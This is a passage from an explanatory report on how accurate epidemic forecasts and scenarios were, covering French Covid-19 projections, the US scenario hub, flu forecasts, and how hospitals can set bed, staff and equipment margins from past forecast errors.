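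Coverage is the share of outcomes that fell inside their prediction intervals. For 95 per cent intervals it should be about 95 per cent, and checking this takes many outcomes. The range between a best and a worst case usually has no stated probability, so its coverage has no target, although most hospital managers would expect demand to fall inside the range nearly every time.

Forecasters could achieve high coverage by publishing very wide intervals. The weighted interval score, where lower is better, discourages this by penalising width as well as misses. For an interval from *l* to *u* that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − *α*, the score is the width, *u* − *l*, plus 2/*α* times the distance by which the outcome falls outside. For a 95 per cent interval, *α* is 0.05, so each bed by which the outcome misses the interval adds 40 points. With 344 beds occupied, an interval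 of 280 to 420 scores 140. An interval of 350 to 370 is only 20 beds wide but misses by 6, so it gets a worse score of 20 + 240 = 260.

Forecasters usually publish several intervals and a median, *m*. If there are *K* intervals with scores *S*₁ to *S*ₖ, and the outcome is *y*, the weighted interval score is

WIS = [½|*y* − *m*| + (*α*₁/2)*S*₁ + … + (*α*ₖ/2)*S*ₖ] / (*K* + ½).

For a single-number forecast, the score equals the absolute error. Evaluators often divide the score by that of a simple comparison model, such as one that assumes no change. A result below 1 means the forecast was better than the simple model.

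### Ten French reports

Starck and Langevin, two independent researchers, used errors of this kind to check the scenarios that informed French policy from 2020 to 2022. They found 37 reports by two modelling teams, one at the Institut Pasteur and one called EPIcx. They left out short-term projections of up to two weeks. They then excluded most of the reports:

| Reason | Reports |
|---|---|
| Health ministry never released the report | 1 |
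| Results already appeared in another report | 5 |
| Assumptions too uncertain to check | 2 |
| Assumptions did not come true | 13 |
| Only positive tests, no hospital figures | 2 |
| Only regional figures | 4 |
| Left for comparison | 10 |

In the remaining reports, they kept only the scenarios whose assumptions about restrictions, vaccination and variants had come true. For example, they used a report of 30 October 2020 because its scenarios included the lockdown announced two days earlier. They then compared hospital admissions, occupied intensive care beds or both with the lowest and highest scenarios left in each report:

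| Date of report | Actual demand |
|---|---|
| 30 October 2020 | Below the best case |
| 8 February 2021 | Slightly below the best case |
| 14 February 2021 | Below the best case |
| 23 February 2021 | Within the range |
| 26 April 2021 | Below the best case |
| 21 May 2021 | Within the range |
| 26 July 2021 | Below the best case |
| 5 August 2021 | Within the range, at the best case |
| 4 October 2021 | Above the worst case |
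| 7 January 2022 | Below the best case |

Demand was below the best case in six reports, within the range in three and above the worst case in one. The three reports whose range contained the outcome were all updates of reports published 10 to 25 days earlier, and in each the modellers had lowered their scenarios.

The errors were large enough to affect hospital plans. At the April 2020 peak, Covid-19 patients occupied 6,937 intensive care beds in France. A month after publication, the worst-case scenarios were typically off by close to 6,000 beds. The middle scenarios were typically off by about a third of that peak, and the best-case scenarios mostly by less than 15 per cent of it.

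Even so, a hospital that planned for the best case every time would have been short of beds after the October 2021 report, and the ranges gave little sign of which end to trust. After one month, the gap between the best and worst cases for intensive care was typically almost as large as the April 2020 peak. Starck and Langevin called a scenario accurate if its error was no more than 15 per cent of that peak. Two to four weeks after publication, eight scenarios passed this test, but only three of them came from reports with a reasonably narrow range. By six to eight weeks, one in four did.

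The scenarios changed quickly between the reports of July and August 2021. The first report, of 26 July, contained more than 100 scenarios for hospital admissions, with peaks ranging from 1,000 to 4,000 a day. The previous record was about 3,000. Vaccine uptake explained part of the range. Peaks were between 1,000 and 2,500 with the best uptake, and between 1,500 and 4,000 with the worst. The rest reflected uncertainty about how well restrictions would work. Actual admissions reached only about half the best case. Ten days after the first report, the modellers published new scenarios about half as high, and actual admissions matched the new best case.

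A hospital that could free beds within a week could have waited for the August report, but one that had to decide in July whether to cancel August's operations would have used numbers at least double the actual figures. The public message also conveyed less uncertainty than the scenarios. That July, the head of the French scientific council told the Senate that the model clearly showed a complicated situation at the end of August, but the scenarios published a few days later ranged from a mild wave to a severe one.

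### How far to trust the French result

The ten reports provide less evidence than ten independent ones would, because nine came from the Institut Pasteur and several covered the same weeks, leaving only six separate periods. In the first report for each period, demand was below the best case five times and above the worst case once. If these reports had been equally likely to be too high or too low, at least five of the six would have been too high about one time in nine, so the result suggests a tendency to overestimate demand but could be due to chance.

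Two of the results are also borderline. Actual admissions were only slightly below the best case of 8 February 2021, and they matched the best case of 5 August. If both count as within the range, the totals become five below, four within and one above. The modellers had not published their data, so Starck and Langevin used software to read the curves off the published charts. They checked the method by reading the past data off the same charts and comparing them with official figures. A small reading error could change a borderline result, but it could not explain a projection that was double the actual figure.

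Excluding 13 reports because their assumptions failed may have had a larger effect. Governments tend to impose new restrictions when an epidemic is getting worse, so this rule may remove the periods when demand was heading towards the upper scenarios. Suppose modellers write 20 unbiased reports, and demand is heading above the middle scenario after ten of them and below it after the other ten. If the government imposes new restrictions in eight of the ten worse periods, those eight reports are excluded, leaving two that look too optimistic and ten that look too pessimistic.

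This selection probably does not explain the whole French result. Of the 16 reports whose assumptions held, ten had national hospital figures, and demand fell below the best case in six of those ten. The same proportion of the 13 excluded reports would give about eight more with national figures. Even if demand would have stayed above the best case in all eight, it would have fallen below it in 6 of 18 reports, or a third. That is a lot for a best case, although the modellers had not said how often demand should fall below it.

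The rule also leaves some self-defeating warnings in the sample. Starck and Langevin could exclude scenarios followed by a new curfew or lockdown, but they could not observe whether people stayed at home after seeing the news. If many did, the projections may have been reasonable when the modellers made them.

The paper's definition of mean error also contains a mistake. The printed formula subtracts the projection from the outcome, which makes overestimates negative, but the text describes positive values as overestimates. The charts follow the text, so the conclusion still holds, but anyone who applies the printed formula to new data will get the sign of the bias wrong.

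### The modellers' own checks

Starck and Langevin counted 16 usable reports, of which the French modellers had publicly compared only 4 with what happened. Those 4 were more accurate than the others. When the modellers checked the report of 8 February 2021, they plotted a curve that does not appear in the original. A hospital that had seen only these checks would have overestimated the scenarios' reliability.

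The Pasteur team also reviewed its scenarios for the Omicron variant. It had published the first on 27 December 2021, with great uncertainty about the effect on hospitals, and updated them on 7 January. In February, Andronico, Tran Kiem and colleagues found that the actual epidemic had been close to the scenario in which people reduced their contacts by 20 per cent in January (*Comparaison des projections réalisées pour évaluer l’impact d’Omicron*, 2022).

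Starck and Langevin object that this comparison left out the scenarios with lower vaccine effectiveness, which they consider more realistic given British data. They also doubt that contacts fell by 20 per cent, because Google's data on people's movements show no major change in that period. The model was accurate if contacts did fall, but too pessimistic if they did not. Movement data are only a rough guide to contacts, so we cannot tell from the available evidence whether contacts fell.

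The accuracy of a scenario also affects estimates of how well restrictions work. Modellers often estimate the benefit of a lockdown by subtracting the actual number of patients from the number their model projects without one. If the model is too pessimistic, the lockdown will appear to have prevented more illness than it did.

Andronico and colleagues wrote before Starck and Langevin's study appeared, and the Pasteur team does not seem to have published a direct reply. Another French group, Massey, Boennec and colleagues, evaluated their own model in *Real-time forecasting of COVID-19-related hospital strain in France* (2024) and found it of modest use for longer forecasts.

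### The US hub

The people who ran the US hub did the largest check of epidemic scenarios. In *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023) examined the hub's 14 public rounds from February 2021 to November 2022. They tested the assumptions and the projections separately, which makes errors in one easier to tell from errors in the other.

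Howerton and colleagues first checked the scenarios' assumptions. They had later data for 19 of the 28 drivers that the organisers had varied. The true value lay between the low and high values for 14 of these, and the other five all concerned vaccine uptake. They could not check the assumptions about restrictions or about how well hypothetical new variants would evade immunity.

To test the models fairly, Howerton and colleagues dropped the 79 of 400 weeks that came after an unforeseen variant had become dominant. In the disrupted projections, such a variant became dominant after an average of 22 weeks. For the remaining weeks, they used only the one or two scenarios in each round that had come closest to reality.

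Even then, the combined models' 95 per cent intervals were too narrow, containing 79 per cent of outcomes for cases and 80 per cent for hospitalisations. Individual models' intervals typically contained only 42 per cent of outcomes for hospitalisations, so combining the models removed much of the overconfidence.

The combined projections were still better than a model that kept numbers at their current level. Their weighted interval score for hospitalisations was 39 per cent lower, although the simple model did better in some rounds. Four-week forecasts beat the projections overall, as Howerton and colleagues expected, because the forecasts used more recent data for most weeks.

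The projections were poor at showing when demand would rise. Howerton and colleagues classified every week in every state as increasing, flat or decreasing, compared with two weeks earlier. The middle projection was right 43 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing. When demand was increasing, it projected an increase only 24 per cent of the time, a decrease 23 per cent of the time and a flat trend about half the time. The four-week forecasts were also right 43 per cent of the time overall.

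Planners could instead watch the upper end of the projections. The 95th percentile, which demand should exceed only 5 per cent of the time, identified 46 per cent of increases. But only 38 per cent of the increases it indicated actually occurred, so a hospital that acted on it would have had many false alarms.

Results also varied between waves. The hub missed the timing and size of the Delta wave, although its assumptions about how easily Delta spread were about right. Howerton and colleagues suggest this happened because vaccine protection faded unexpectedly fast, Delta differed in other ways, and people behaved differently after a quiet early summer.

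The projections for the first Omicron wave were much better and followed its course well for three months. The organisers already had early data from South Africa, and people's behaviour was fairly stable. In the last three rounds, the hub got the size of later waves roughly right but was less accurate about their timing.

An accurate projection was not always evidence of a good model. If the models were sound, the scenarios with assumptions closest to reality should have given the most accurate projections, but they did so in only 24 of 42 comparisons. In some of the others, a wrong assumption and a model error had probably cancelled out.

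### What this means for a hospital

A hospital should expect demand to exceed the upper bound of a published range more often than the range's stated coverage implies. In the invented region, if the 95 per cent interval is accurate, demand on day 21 will exceed its upper bound of 337 beds about one time in 40. If the true coverage is 80 per cent and misses are equally common on both sides, demand will exceed 337 beds one time in ten.

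The actual risk may be even higher, because Howerton and colleagues picked out the most realistic scenarios afterwards, while a hospital has to choose among all four before it knows which will be most accurate. They also tested national and state figures, which vary less than patient numbers in a single hospital.

Because the hub missed most increases, its projections could not replace a trigger based on current admissions. A hospital could use the projections to decide how large a reserve to prepare, and use current admissions to decide when to open it. Howerton and colleagues did not test how well this would have worked. They note that planning around the pessimistic projections could have led to too many or too few beds, and that a separate study would be needed to find out.

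### Short-term forecasts in recent winters

Forecasts that cover only a few weeks avoid many of these problems, but they still tend to go wrong when an epidemic changes direction.

In the United States, 34 teams submitted forecasts of influenza admissions for winter 2025/26 to FluSight, a CDC forecasting project. FluSight's published forecasts, such as CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026), covered the current week and the next two. CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026) ranks the combined forecast seventh of 39 models and lists it among the 12 that did better in every state than repeating the previous week's admissions.

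Admissions peaked at more than 40,000 in the week to 27 December. The steep rise in late December and the fall in mid-January were both outside the combined forecast's 95 per cent intervals. A hospital that relied on the forecast would have been short of beds at the peak and kept beds empty afterwards.

*A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* compares many seasons and finds that no type of model was consistently the best, so a hospital cannot solve the problem by switching to the six models that ranked higher. Combined forecasts did better overall and remain the safer choice, even if another model ranks higher in a given year.

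German forecasters had similar trouble with the peak in the winter of 2024/25. *Multi-model forecasting of respiratory disease activity in Germany during the 2024–2025 season* (Schienle, 2026) evaluates eight models of visits to family doctors and of hospital admissions for severe respiratory infections. Over the whole season, the prediction intervals contained about as many outcomes as they should, and most models did better than simple comparison models. But many of the forecast curves were too flat and turned down too early. For hospital admissions, these curves turned down in late January, but the real peak came in mid-February. A hospital that relied on them might have ended its extra shifts two or three weeks too soon.

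Good average results can hide errors in the busiest weeks because most weeks of a season are fairly easy to forecast. Suppose a region has 30 weeks of forecasts, and the 95 per cent intervals contain the observed value in all but two. Coverage is 93 per cent, close to the intended 95. But if those two weeks were the busiest, the forecasts failed when the hospital most needed them. Evaluators should therefore report coverage separately for the weeks of rapid growth and the weeks around the peak.

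### A general bias or a French one?

Overestimates have occurred outside France too. In August 2025 the CDC expected the coming winter's peak in Covid-19 hospitalisations to be similar to the previous winter's (within 20 per cent) or higher. In December, weeks before the actual peak, it repeated that it expected a similar peak. According to the CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation*, the peak was 2.0 admissions per 100,000 people a week, less than half the previous winter's 4.2.

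The CDC modelled one scenario with a new variant that partly evaded immunity and one without. It concluded that the results overestimated the size of the peak but gave a useful estimate of its date, accurate to within about a week. It suggested explanations for the overestimate, including immunity from a large summer wave, the absence of a new variant and less complete reporting.

The error mattered little for total bed numbers. The combined peak for Covid-19, influenza and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) was 15 per cent below the previous winter's, within the range the CDC had expected. A hospital using the outlook would have had about the right number of beds but expected too many Covid-19 patients.

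Freiburg's first forecast and the NHS's influenza forecast of December 2025 were also too high. People are more likely to write about a forecast that was badly wrong, so these cases are not a fair sample. Toronto's default projection stayed close to the number of patients for two and a half weeks, and Austria's forecasters underestimated the rise in cases in October 2020.

The likely causes of the French errors could also affect models elsewhere. Starck and Langevin suggest that the modellers may have underestimated the effect of restrictions. They also point out that epidemic models commonly assume everyone within a group is equally likely to meet everyone else. People mostly meet the same few others, so an infection can run out of new people to infect sooner than the model predicts. If this simplification were enough to cause a strong bias, the US hub should show one as well, because most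 of its models were of the same broad type. Howerton and colleagues did not report the mean error, so a bias is possible, but the hub was not consistently too pessimistic, because it missed three-quarters of increases. The German forecasts, which were too flat around the peak, also tended to underestimate demand.

The evidence shows that one French team's longer-term scenarios were usually too high, and that scenarios elsewhere sometimes were too, but it does not show a general pessimistic bias. Short-term forecasts miss in both directions and are often too low before a peak and too high after it. A hospital in another country therefore has no good reason to assume that its best case is the most likely outcome.

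Other countries could test this with studies like the French one. Starck and Langevin recommend that modellers publish the data behind their scenarios and that independent teams evaluate every report that can fairly be compared with what happened. It would also help if modellers stated in advance which assumptions must hold for a comparison to be fair, so that nobody could choose which reports to evaluate after seeing the results.

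## Using forecast errors in the next plan

Once a hospital has measured its past forecast errors, it can use them to decide how many beds to add to the next forecast. It should use its own errors where it can, because those of French or American modellers come from different models and patients. This requires a record of every forecast, which can be a simple spreadsheet.

### The error record

A planner adds a row to a table on the day of each forecast. The row gives the date of the forecast, the date it is for, the date of the latest data, the main assumptions and the expected number of beds. The planner also notes whether admissions appear to have been rising or falling over the past week. Later, the planner fills in the outcome and whether the assumptions came true, and leaves the rest of the row unchanged.

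Suppose the invented region kept such a record during an earlier wave and made a three-week forecast every three weeks:

| Forecast | Admissions at the time | Beds forecast | Beds occupied three weeks later | Outcome divided by forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rising | 50 | 70 | 1.4 |
| 2 | Rising | 80 | 136 | 1.7 |
| 3 | Rising | 150 | 180 | 1.2 |
| 4 | Rising | 200 | 220 | 1.1 |
| 5 | Rising | 240 | 216 | 0.9 |
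| 6 | Falling | 200 | 120 | 0.6 |
| 7 | Falling | 100 | 70 | 0.7 |
| 8 | Falling | 60 | 48 | 0.8 |
| 9 | Falling | 40 | 36 | 0.9 |
| 10 | Falling | 30 | 30 | 1.0 |

A ratio above 1 means the region needed more beds than forecast. Ratios are more useful here than differences in beds, because planners can apply them to a forecast of any size.

Each record should contain only forecasts made equally far ahead. One-week forecasts are usually more accurate than three-week ones, so a region that can open a ward within a week should keep a separate record of one-week forecasts and use it to set the margin for that ward.

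When planners work out the margin, they should include the error from a forecast made just before an unexpected lockdown. Such a forecast is not a fair test of the model, but the next one may fail for the same reason.

### Bias and scatter

Planners can correct forecasts that are nearly always too high, or too low, by a similar proportion. Suppose a neighbouring region's last five ratios of actual to forecast demand were 0.70, 0.75, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.85. They average 0.78, so its planners should lower a new forecast of 256 beds to 200. Adding a small margin brings the figure to 218, which is 0.85 times the original forecast. Multiplying by 0.85 would have given enough beds in all five past cases.

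Planners should look for the cause of the error before correcting for it. If the old forecasts were too high because the modellers assumed too long a hospital stay, and they have since shortened it, multiplying the new forecasts by 0.78 would correct the same error twice.

In the invented region, the five forecasts from the rising phase have an average ratio of 1.26, and the five from the falling phase 0.80. Like the German forecasters, the region's forecasters did not expect the numbers to rise or fall as steeply as they did. The errors from the two phases nearly cancel, so the average of all ten ratios is 1.03. Planners who looked only at that average could mistake the errors for scatter, which they cannot correct and have to cover with a margin.

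The region could therefore raise its forecasts by about a quarter while admissions are rising and lower them by a fifth while admissions are falling. Both corrections are rough, because each rests on five cases. Lowering a forecast is riskier than raising it, since admissions may rise again just after the planners have closed the extra wards.

### Working out the margin

The region's forecasters now expect 256 occupied beds in three weeks. If planners judge a missing bed to be three times as bad as an idle one, they need at least a 75 per cent chance of having enough. They sort the past ratios from lowest to highest:

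0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.7

Seven of the ten ratios are 1.1 or lower, which is just short of three quarters. Eight are 1.2 or lower, so the planners multiply 256 by 1.2 and prepare 307 beds. If a missing bed were nine times as bad as an unused one, they would need to cover nine cases out of ten, so they would use a ratio of 1.4 and prepare 358 beds.

Ten cases are too few to make this result very reliable. If the next forecast's ratio is equally likely to take any rank among the past ones, the chance that it will be no higher than the eighth-lowest of the ten is 8/11, or 73 per cent, which is below the target. The true chance could easily be as low as 50 per cent or as high as 90 per cent.

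The ten cases also come from a single wave, and the next wave may behave differently. Forecasting every week would produce more rows, but each would add less evidence, because three-week forecasts made a week apart cover two of the same weeks.

The right factor also depends on whether admissions are rising or falling. If they are rising, the fairest comparison is the rising phase of the last wave, when a factor of 1.2 would have been enough in only three of five cases and covering four would have taken 1.4. A region with rising admissions should therefore favour 358 beds, unless it can open the last 51 quickly.

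### Counting the same uncertainty twice

The 20 per cent margin should not be added to the pessimistic scenario, because it measures how far outcomes have strayed from the middle forecast, and that scenario already assumes a large departure from it. The pessimistic scenario needs 423 beds, or 1.65 times the middle forecast, a ratio that would have been enough in nine of the ten past cases. Adding the margin would take another 85 beds from other patients and bring the total to 508, almost twice the forecast and a higher ratio than the region needed in any of those cases.

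Margins can also compound as a forecast passes from one office to the next. If the modellers, the regional planners and the hospital managers each add 20 per cent without telling the others, a forecast of 256 beds becomes 442, more than in the pessimistic scenario. Planners can prevent this by passing on the unadjusted forecast along with the margin.

Adding a margin to a pessimistic scenario is reasonable if the margin covers something the scenario leaves out. For example, the scenario may assume an unusually fast epidemic but an average length of stay. Planners can then add a margin for longer stays, based only on past errors in forecasting length of stay.

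### Ventilators, gowns and nurses

Planners should set separate margins for beds, staff and equipment, because mistakes differ in how much they cost and whether they can be reversed. The British ventilator programme is an example involving a machine that is expensive but easy to store.

In March 2020 the NHS's estimate of the ventilator beds it might need fell from 90,000 to 17,500. The National Audit Office found that Covid-19 patients occupied 2,849 in England around the peak, so the ratios of actual to estimated beds in an error record would be 0.03 and 0.16. Both estimates were reasonable worst cases rather than forecasts, and restrictions on contact then reduced the number of patients. Without a column for assumptions in the record, planners would treat the ratios as a steady bias, cut the next estimate to a sixth and order too few ventilators.

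The programme cost about £569 million. About £113 million of that went on designs, components and factory capacity for machines the government never bought. By mid-September hospitals had received only about 2,150 of the new machines, and most of the rest were in warehouses. The government had also bought 750 transport ventilators that doctors were not comfortable using in intensive care, so a count of machines overstated what hospitals could use.

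Much of this surplus was deliberate. On 15 April, when the peak had arrived and demand was far below the worst case, ministers set a target of 30,000 ventilators to cover regional differences and a possible second wave. New ventilators cost an average of about £20,000 and remain usable in later waves, so a large surplus is easy to justify if there are enough nurses to staff them. At the normal 5.6 full-time nurses per intensive care patient, using all 30,000 at once would take 168,000 nurses.

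Protective clothing was a far more expensive mistake. *Module 5 Report* (Hallett, 2026), the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's report on procurement, found that the UK's governments spent about £14.9 billion on it and wasted almost £10 billion. Wrong estimates of demand may not have been the only cause, since governments also risked buying substandard goods at prices that rose daily. But buyers could not easily see how much stock there was or how fast staff were using it. Without those figures, nobody could keep a record of forecast errors for gowns or notice in time that orders had exceeded use.

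Training too many intensive care nurses is a milder error than training too few, which leaves a shortage that lasts for months. The extra nurses can work elsewhere in the hospital once the epidemic is over, and British hospitals had many vacancies to fill. Planners should therefore allow the largest margin for nursing, although in 2020 it was much easier to order machines than to train nurses.

### The Nightingale hospitals

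England's seven Nightingale hospitals were another attempt to prepare for the worst case. The NHS built them in conference centres and other large buildings from late March 2020, and the first, in London, opened 11 days after its approval. These figures from DHSC cover both of the first two waves:

| | Covid-19 inpatients | Other uses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | 57 | 71 other patients, vaccination | £132.4 million |
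| Manchester | 84 | 350 other patients | £55.2 million |
| Birmingham | 0 | None | £50.4 million |
| Bristol | 0 | Eye assessments, children's day cases | £37.3 million |
| Harrogate | 0 | 5,044 scans and tests | £32.5 million |
| Exeter | 125 or 247 | 3,412 scans, staff training | £30.1 million |
| Sunderland | 0 | Vaccination | £20.5 million |

The total was £358 million. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, reports a similar estimate of £362 million from the National Audit Office, well below the £532 million the government once expected. The records contain two different patient counts for Exeter, so the seven hospitals treated either 266 or 388 people with Covid-19, at roughly £0.9 million to £1.3 million per patient.

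The Nightingale hospitals were a reserve that planners hoped nobody would need. In its statement to the Inquiry, NHS England called them "capacity of last resort", for use only when the existing hospitals could stretch no further. Cost per patient is therefore a poor test of them, and it is better to ask whether they could have taken large numbers of patients in the worst case.

Staffing makes this doubtful. The King's Fund (2021) noted that the largest sites were reportedly planned to have 4,000 beds, which would have needed 16,000 staff, more than almost any hospital in England employed. The NHS already had 100,000 vacancies when the pandemic began. Nearly all the clinical staff had to come from other hospitals in the same region, and in London this caused tension when those hospitals needed their staff back.

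NHS England's own plans also suggest that usable capacity was much smaller than the floor space. In June 2020 it decided to keep the sites ready for a second wave, and in the autumn it set out how some of them would reopen:

| | Beds to keep available | Beds to open first | Notice needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manchester | 633 | 30 | 7 days |
| Harrogate | 495 | 30 | 5 days |
| Bristol | 301 | 6, rising to 30 | 7 days |

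The three sites had room for 1,429 beds but would have started with 66. A planner who entered 1,429 in a capacity table would have greatly overstated the help available within a week.

Some sites were also designed for the wrong patients. The first plans were for people with lung failure alone, but doctors then learned that Covid-19 could damage several organs. Patients who needed dialysis, for instance, had to go back to an ordinary hospital. A record of bed numbers alone would not show this mistake, so the error record should also have a column for the kind of care patients turned out to need.

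Exeter is a partial exception. It was the last site to open, in July 2020, almost three months after the first peak, but it treated more Covid-19 patients than any other. Planners intended it to offer both ventilation and ordinary oxygen treatment, starting with 24 beds and growing to as many as 116. The local NHS later bought the building and still had a use for it. Most of the other sites left little of lasting use, and setting up all seven accounted for around £218 million of their total cost.

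### Empty beds in an overwhelmed system

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *We coped, but only just* (2026) concluded that English hospitals did not have capacity to spare, even though the Nightingales were almost empty. Health ministers had maintained that the system was never overwhelmed, but the Inquiry found that "there was clearly overwhelm" and that the UK's healthcare systems came close to collapse.

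At the peak in January 2021, English hospitals had more than 34,000 Covid-19 patients, and almost 4,000 more arrived each day. Building, a trade magazine, reported worst-case projections that London would be between 1,932 and 5,422 beds short within the week. Hospitals were moving critically ill patients from London and the south-east to the West Country, according to HuffPost UK. At the same time, the London Nightingale hospital was being turned into a vaccination centre.

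Opening it would have done little to relieve the shortage. Suppose the invented region has 280 intensive care nurses, enough for 50 patients at normal ratios, and opens a hall with 100 more beds. If half the nurses move there, the region can still treat only 50 patients at normal staffing. If each nurse takes two patients, the region can treat 100, but its existing hospitals could also do that if they had the space, and they would keep patients close to kidney specialists, scanners and operating theatres. The hall is useful only if the hospitals run out of space before they run out of nurses.

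McCabe, Schmit and colleagues (2020) reached a similar view of the first wave in Report 27 from Imperial College London. They compared demand in April and May 2020 with hospital capacity before and after five measures: cancelling planned surgery, opening field hospitals, using private hospitals, and bringing in former and newly qualified staff. Without these measures, the NHS could not have treated everyone. Even with them, it could not have treated any planned critical care patients at the peak. Critical care would have run short of nurses, beds and junior doctors, but not ventilators, while beds were the limit on general wards.

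The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's findings also show that the error record may undercount the patients who needed ventilators. NHS England stated that no patient who needed a ventilator went without one, but the Inquiry found that hospitals did not admit some seriously ill patients to intensive care. Both statements could be true if doctors became more selective about whom to ventilate, because a patient they did not select would not count as needing a ventilator.

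The number of occupied beds measures the care that hospitals gave, which can be less than patients needed. When a hospital is full, its occupancy stops rising even if demand keeps rising. Suppose the region forecasts 60 intensive care patients, has room for 50 and fills every bed. The ratio of occupied beds to forecast patients is 0.83, so the forecast looks too high, although 70 people may have needed a bed. If planners then lower the next forecast, they will repeat the shortage. Planners should mark every week in which a hospital was full, and record how many patients it turned away or transferred and how many patients each nurse had.

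### Transfers between hospitals

A region can also reduce the harm from a wrong forecast by making plans that depend less on the forecast's accuracy. For example, if it can move patients between hospitals, it can rely more on a regional forecast, which is usually more accurate than a forecast for one hospital.

Suppose three hospitals in the invented region have 40 staffed beds each for epidemic patients:

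| | Forecast | Patients needing a bed | Free or missing beds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 30 | 28 | 12 free |
| Hospital B | 35 | 33 | 7 free |
| Hospital C | 40 | 52 | 12 missing |
| All three | 105 | 113 | 7 free |

The forecast for hospital C was too low by 12 beds, or 30 per cent of the forecast, but the regional forecast was too low by only 8 per cent. If hospital C can send 12 patients to the other two, nobody goes without a bed. Without transfers, it would have needed a 30 per cent margin.

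A manager can work out the transfers between three hospitals on paper, and use a computer to search for the best set of transfers between thirty. Let *x*ᵢⱼ be the number of patients who move from hospital *i* to hospital *j*, and *d*ᵢⱼ the travel time between them. The program looks for the transfers that minimize the sum of all *d*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢⱼ while leaving no hospital with more patients than staffed beds. Planners can add rules, such as a limit on how many patients the ambulance service can move in a day.

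The calculation depends on an accurate count of free staffed beds, so the hospitals have to update that count at least daily. It also cannot add beds. If demand had been 30 per cent above forecast at all three hospitals, they would have needed about 137 beds and had 120. A region should therefore check its error record to see whether demand tends to exceed the forecasts at its hospitals at the same time. If it does, each hospital needs nearly as large a margin as it would alone.

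### Opening wards in steps

Planners can also rely less on a forecast by opening the reserve in stages. In the invented region, they could open 256 beds, prepare another 51 to reach 307, and decide about the next 51 after another week of data.

NHS England adopted this approach for the Nightingales in June 2020. Each site was to have a plan to open a set number of beds within five days and more after that, with a week's supplies in store. Its decisions still depended on forecasts. In early October, NHS England expected that, if trends continued, it would need the Manchester site before new restrictions could take effect. The site reopened that month but admitted no Covid-19 patients. It was meant to take people recovering from other illnesses, so the NHS could still use it for 350 of them.

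When the Omicron variant arrived in late 2021, NHS England changed the design. It planned eight temporary "surge hubs" on the grounds of existing hospitals, where patients would be close to specialists and equipment. Seven would hold about 100 patients each and one would hold 55. The hubs would mainly take people who no longer needed frequent medical attention, so students, therapists and healthcare assistants could provide much of the care and leave nurses free for sicker patients. By 12 January 2022 the hubs had cost about £10.6 million. They addressed the staff shortage better than a larger hall would have, although they still needed workers whom hospitals were short of during a wave of staff sickness.

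### Postponing operations with a restart date

Hospitals can free beds fastest by postponing operations, and they can reverse that decision if the expected epidemic patients do not come. But a long delay can cause harm that cannot be undone. The Inquiry found that some people in the UK waiting for a hip replacement got so much worse that surgery was no longer possible. Hospitals that plan to postpone operations should therefore also plan when to restart them.

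McCabe and colleagues calculated how far the number of Covid-19 patients in England's critical care units would have to fall first:

| Planned critical care patients that hospitals could treat | If they kept the extra capacity | If they gave it up |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,530 Covid-19 patients | 1,210 Covid-19 patients |
| All | 1,550 Covid-19 patients | 320 Covid-19 patients |

Hospitals that closed their extra beds and sent staff home after the peak would have had to wait much longer to resume all planned care. McCabe and colleagues advised keeping the extra general ward capacity until fewer than 7,500 Covid-19 patients were on general wards. A half-empty extra ward is what allows surgery to restart, though a manager may see it as a forecasting error and want to close it.

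Scaled down to a million people, the thresholds for treating all planned patients are about 28 epidemic patients in intensive care with the extra capacity and 6 without it. The invented region has 19 such patients in its optimistic scenario and 31 in its middle one, so if it keeps its extra staff and beds, it can resume all planned critical care in the optimistic scenario but only part of it in the middle one. These thresholds come from one model of one country in 2020, so the region should replace them with its own numbers.

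A hospital could postpone operations for two weeks at a time and restart them on the last day unless more than 28 epidemic patients are in intensive care. Managers would then have to justify each extension, and patients would know when to expect a decision. Surgeons should be able to exempt patients who cannot safely wait two weeks.

### When no margin is enough

All these methods assume that demand will be somewhere near what hospitals can provide. *Transforming pandemic influenza antiviral stockpiling using a capacity-based approach*, which Nir Gavish and Amit Huppert published in November 2026, tests what happens when it is not. It uses official American scenarios in which a quarter of the population falls ill within about six weeks, and it puts the most that US hospitals could absorb at 150,000 extra patients at one time. It then makes the generous assumption that every ill person receives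 antiviral drugs, which reduce the risk of needing hospital by 30 to 60 per cent:

| Scenario | Share of ill people needing hospital | Peak beds without drugs | Peak beds with drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 1.25% | 210,000 | Up to 150,000 |
| Severe | 6% | 1 million | 400,000 to 700,000 |
| Very severe | 12% | 2 million | 800,000 to 1.4 million |

Even after everyone has been treated, demand is about five to nine times capacity in the very severe scenario, which resembles the 1918 pandemic, and three to five times capacity in the severe one. With demand this far above capacity, a forecast error of 20 or 40 per cent would make no difference to what hospitals could do.

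Even the moderate result depends on a favourably short hospital stay. Gavish and Huppert used four days, which they regard as too short for the sickest patients. Peak demand in their model rises in proportion to the length of stay, so with the eight-day stay used for the invented region, the moderate pandemic would need up to 300,000 beds despite the drugs, twice what the hospitals could absorb.

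In the severe scenario, only lower transmission kept the peak below the bed limit. When Gavish and Huppert combined the drugs with restrictions that reduced the reproduction number from 1.56 to 1.12, the peak fell to between 80,000 and 145,000 beds and came about three weeks later. Three weeks is enough time to clear wards, but not to train intensive care nurses. The upper figure is only 3 per cent below the limit, so the hospitals would fill again if the restrictions were slightly less effective.

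Hospitals also need rules for when restrictions come too late or fail. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Impact of Covid-19 pandemic on healthcare systems in the 4 nations* recommends publishing a framework for deciding who receives intensive care when capacity runs out, setting clear triggers for its use, and testing it in pandemic exercises. During Covid-19, doctors worried that they had no such guidance.
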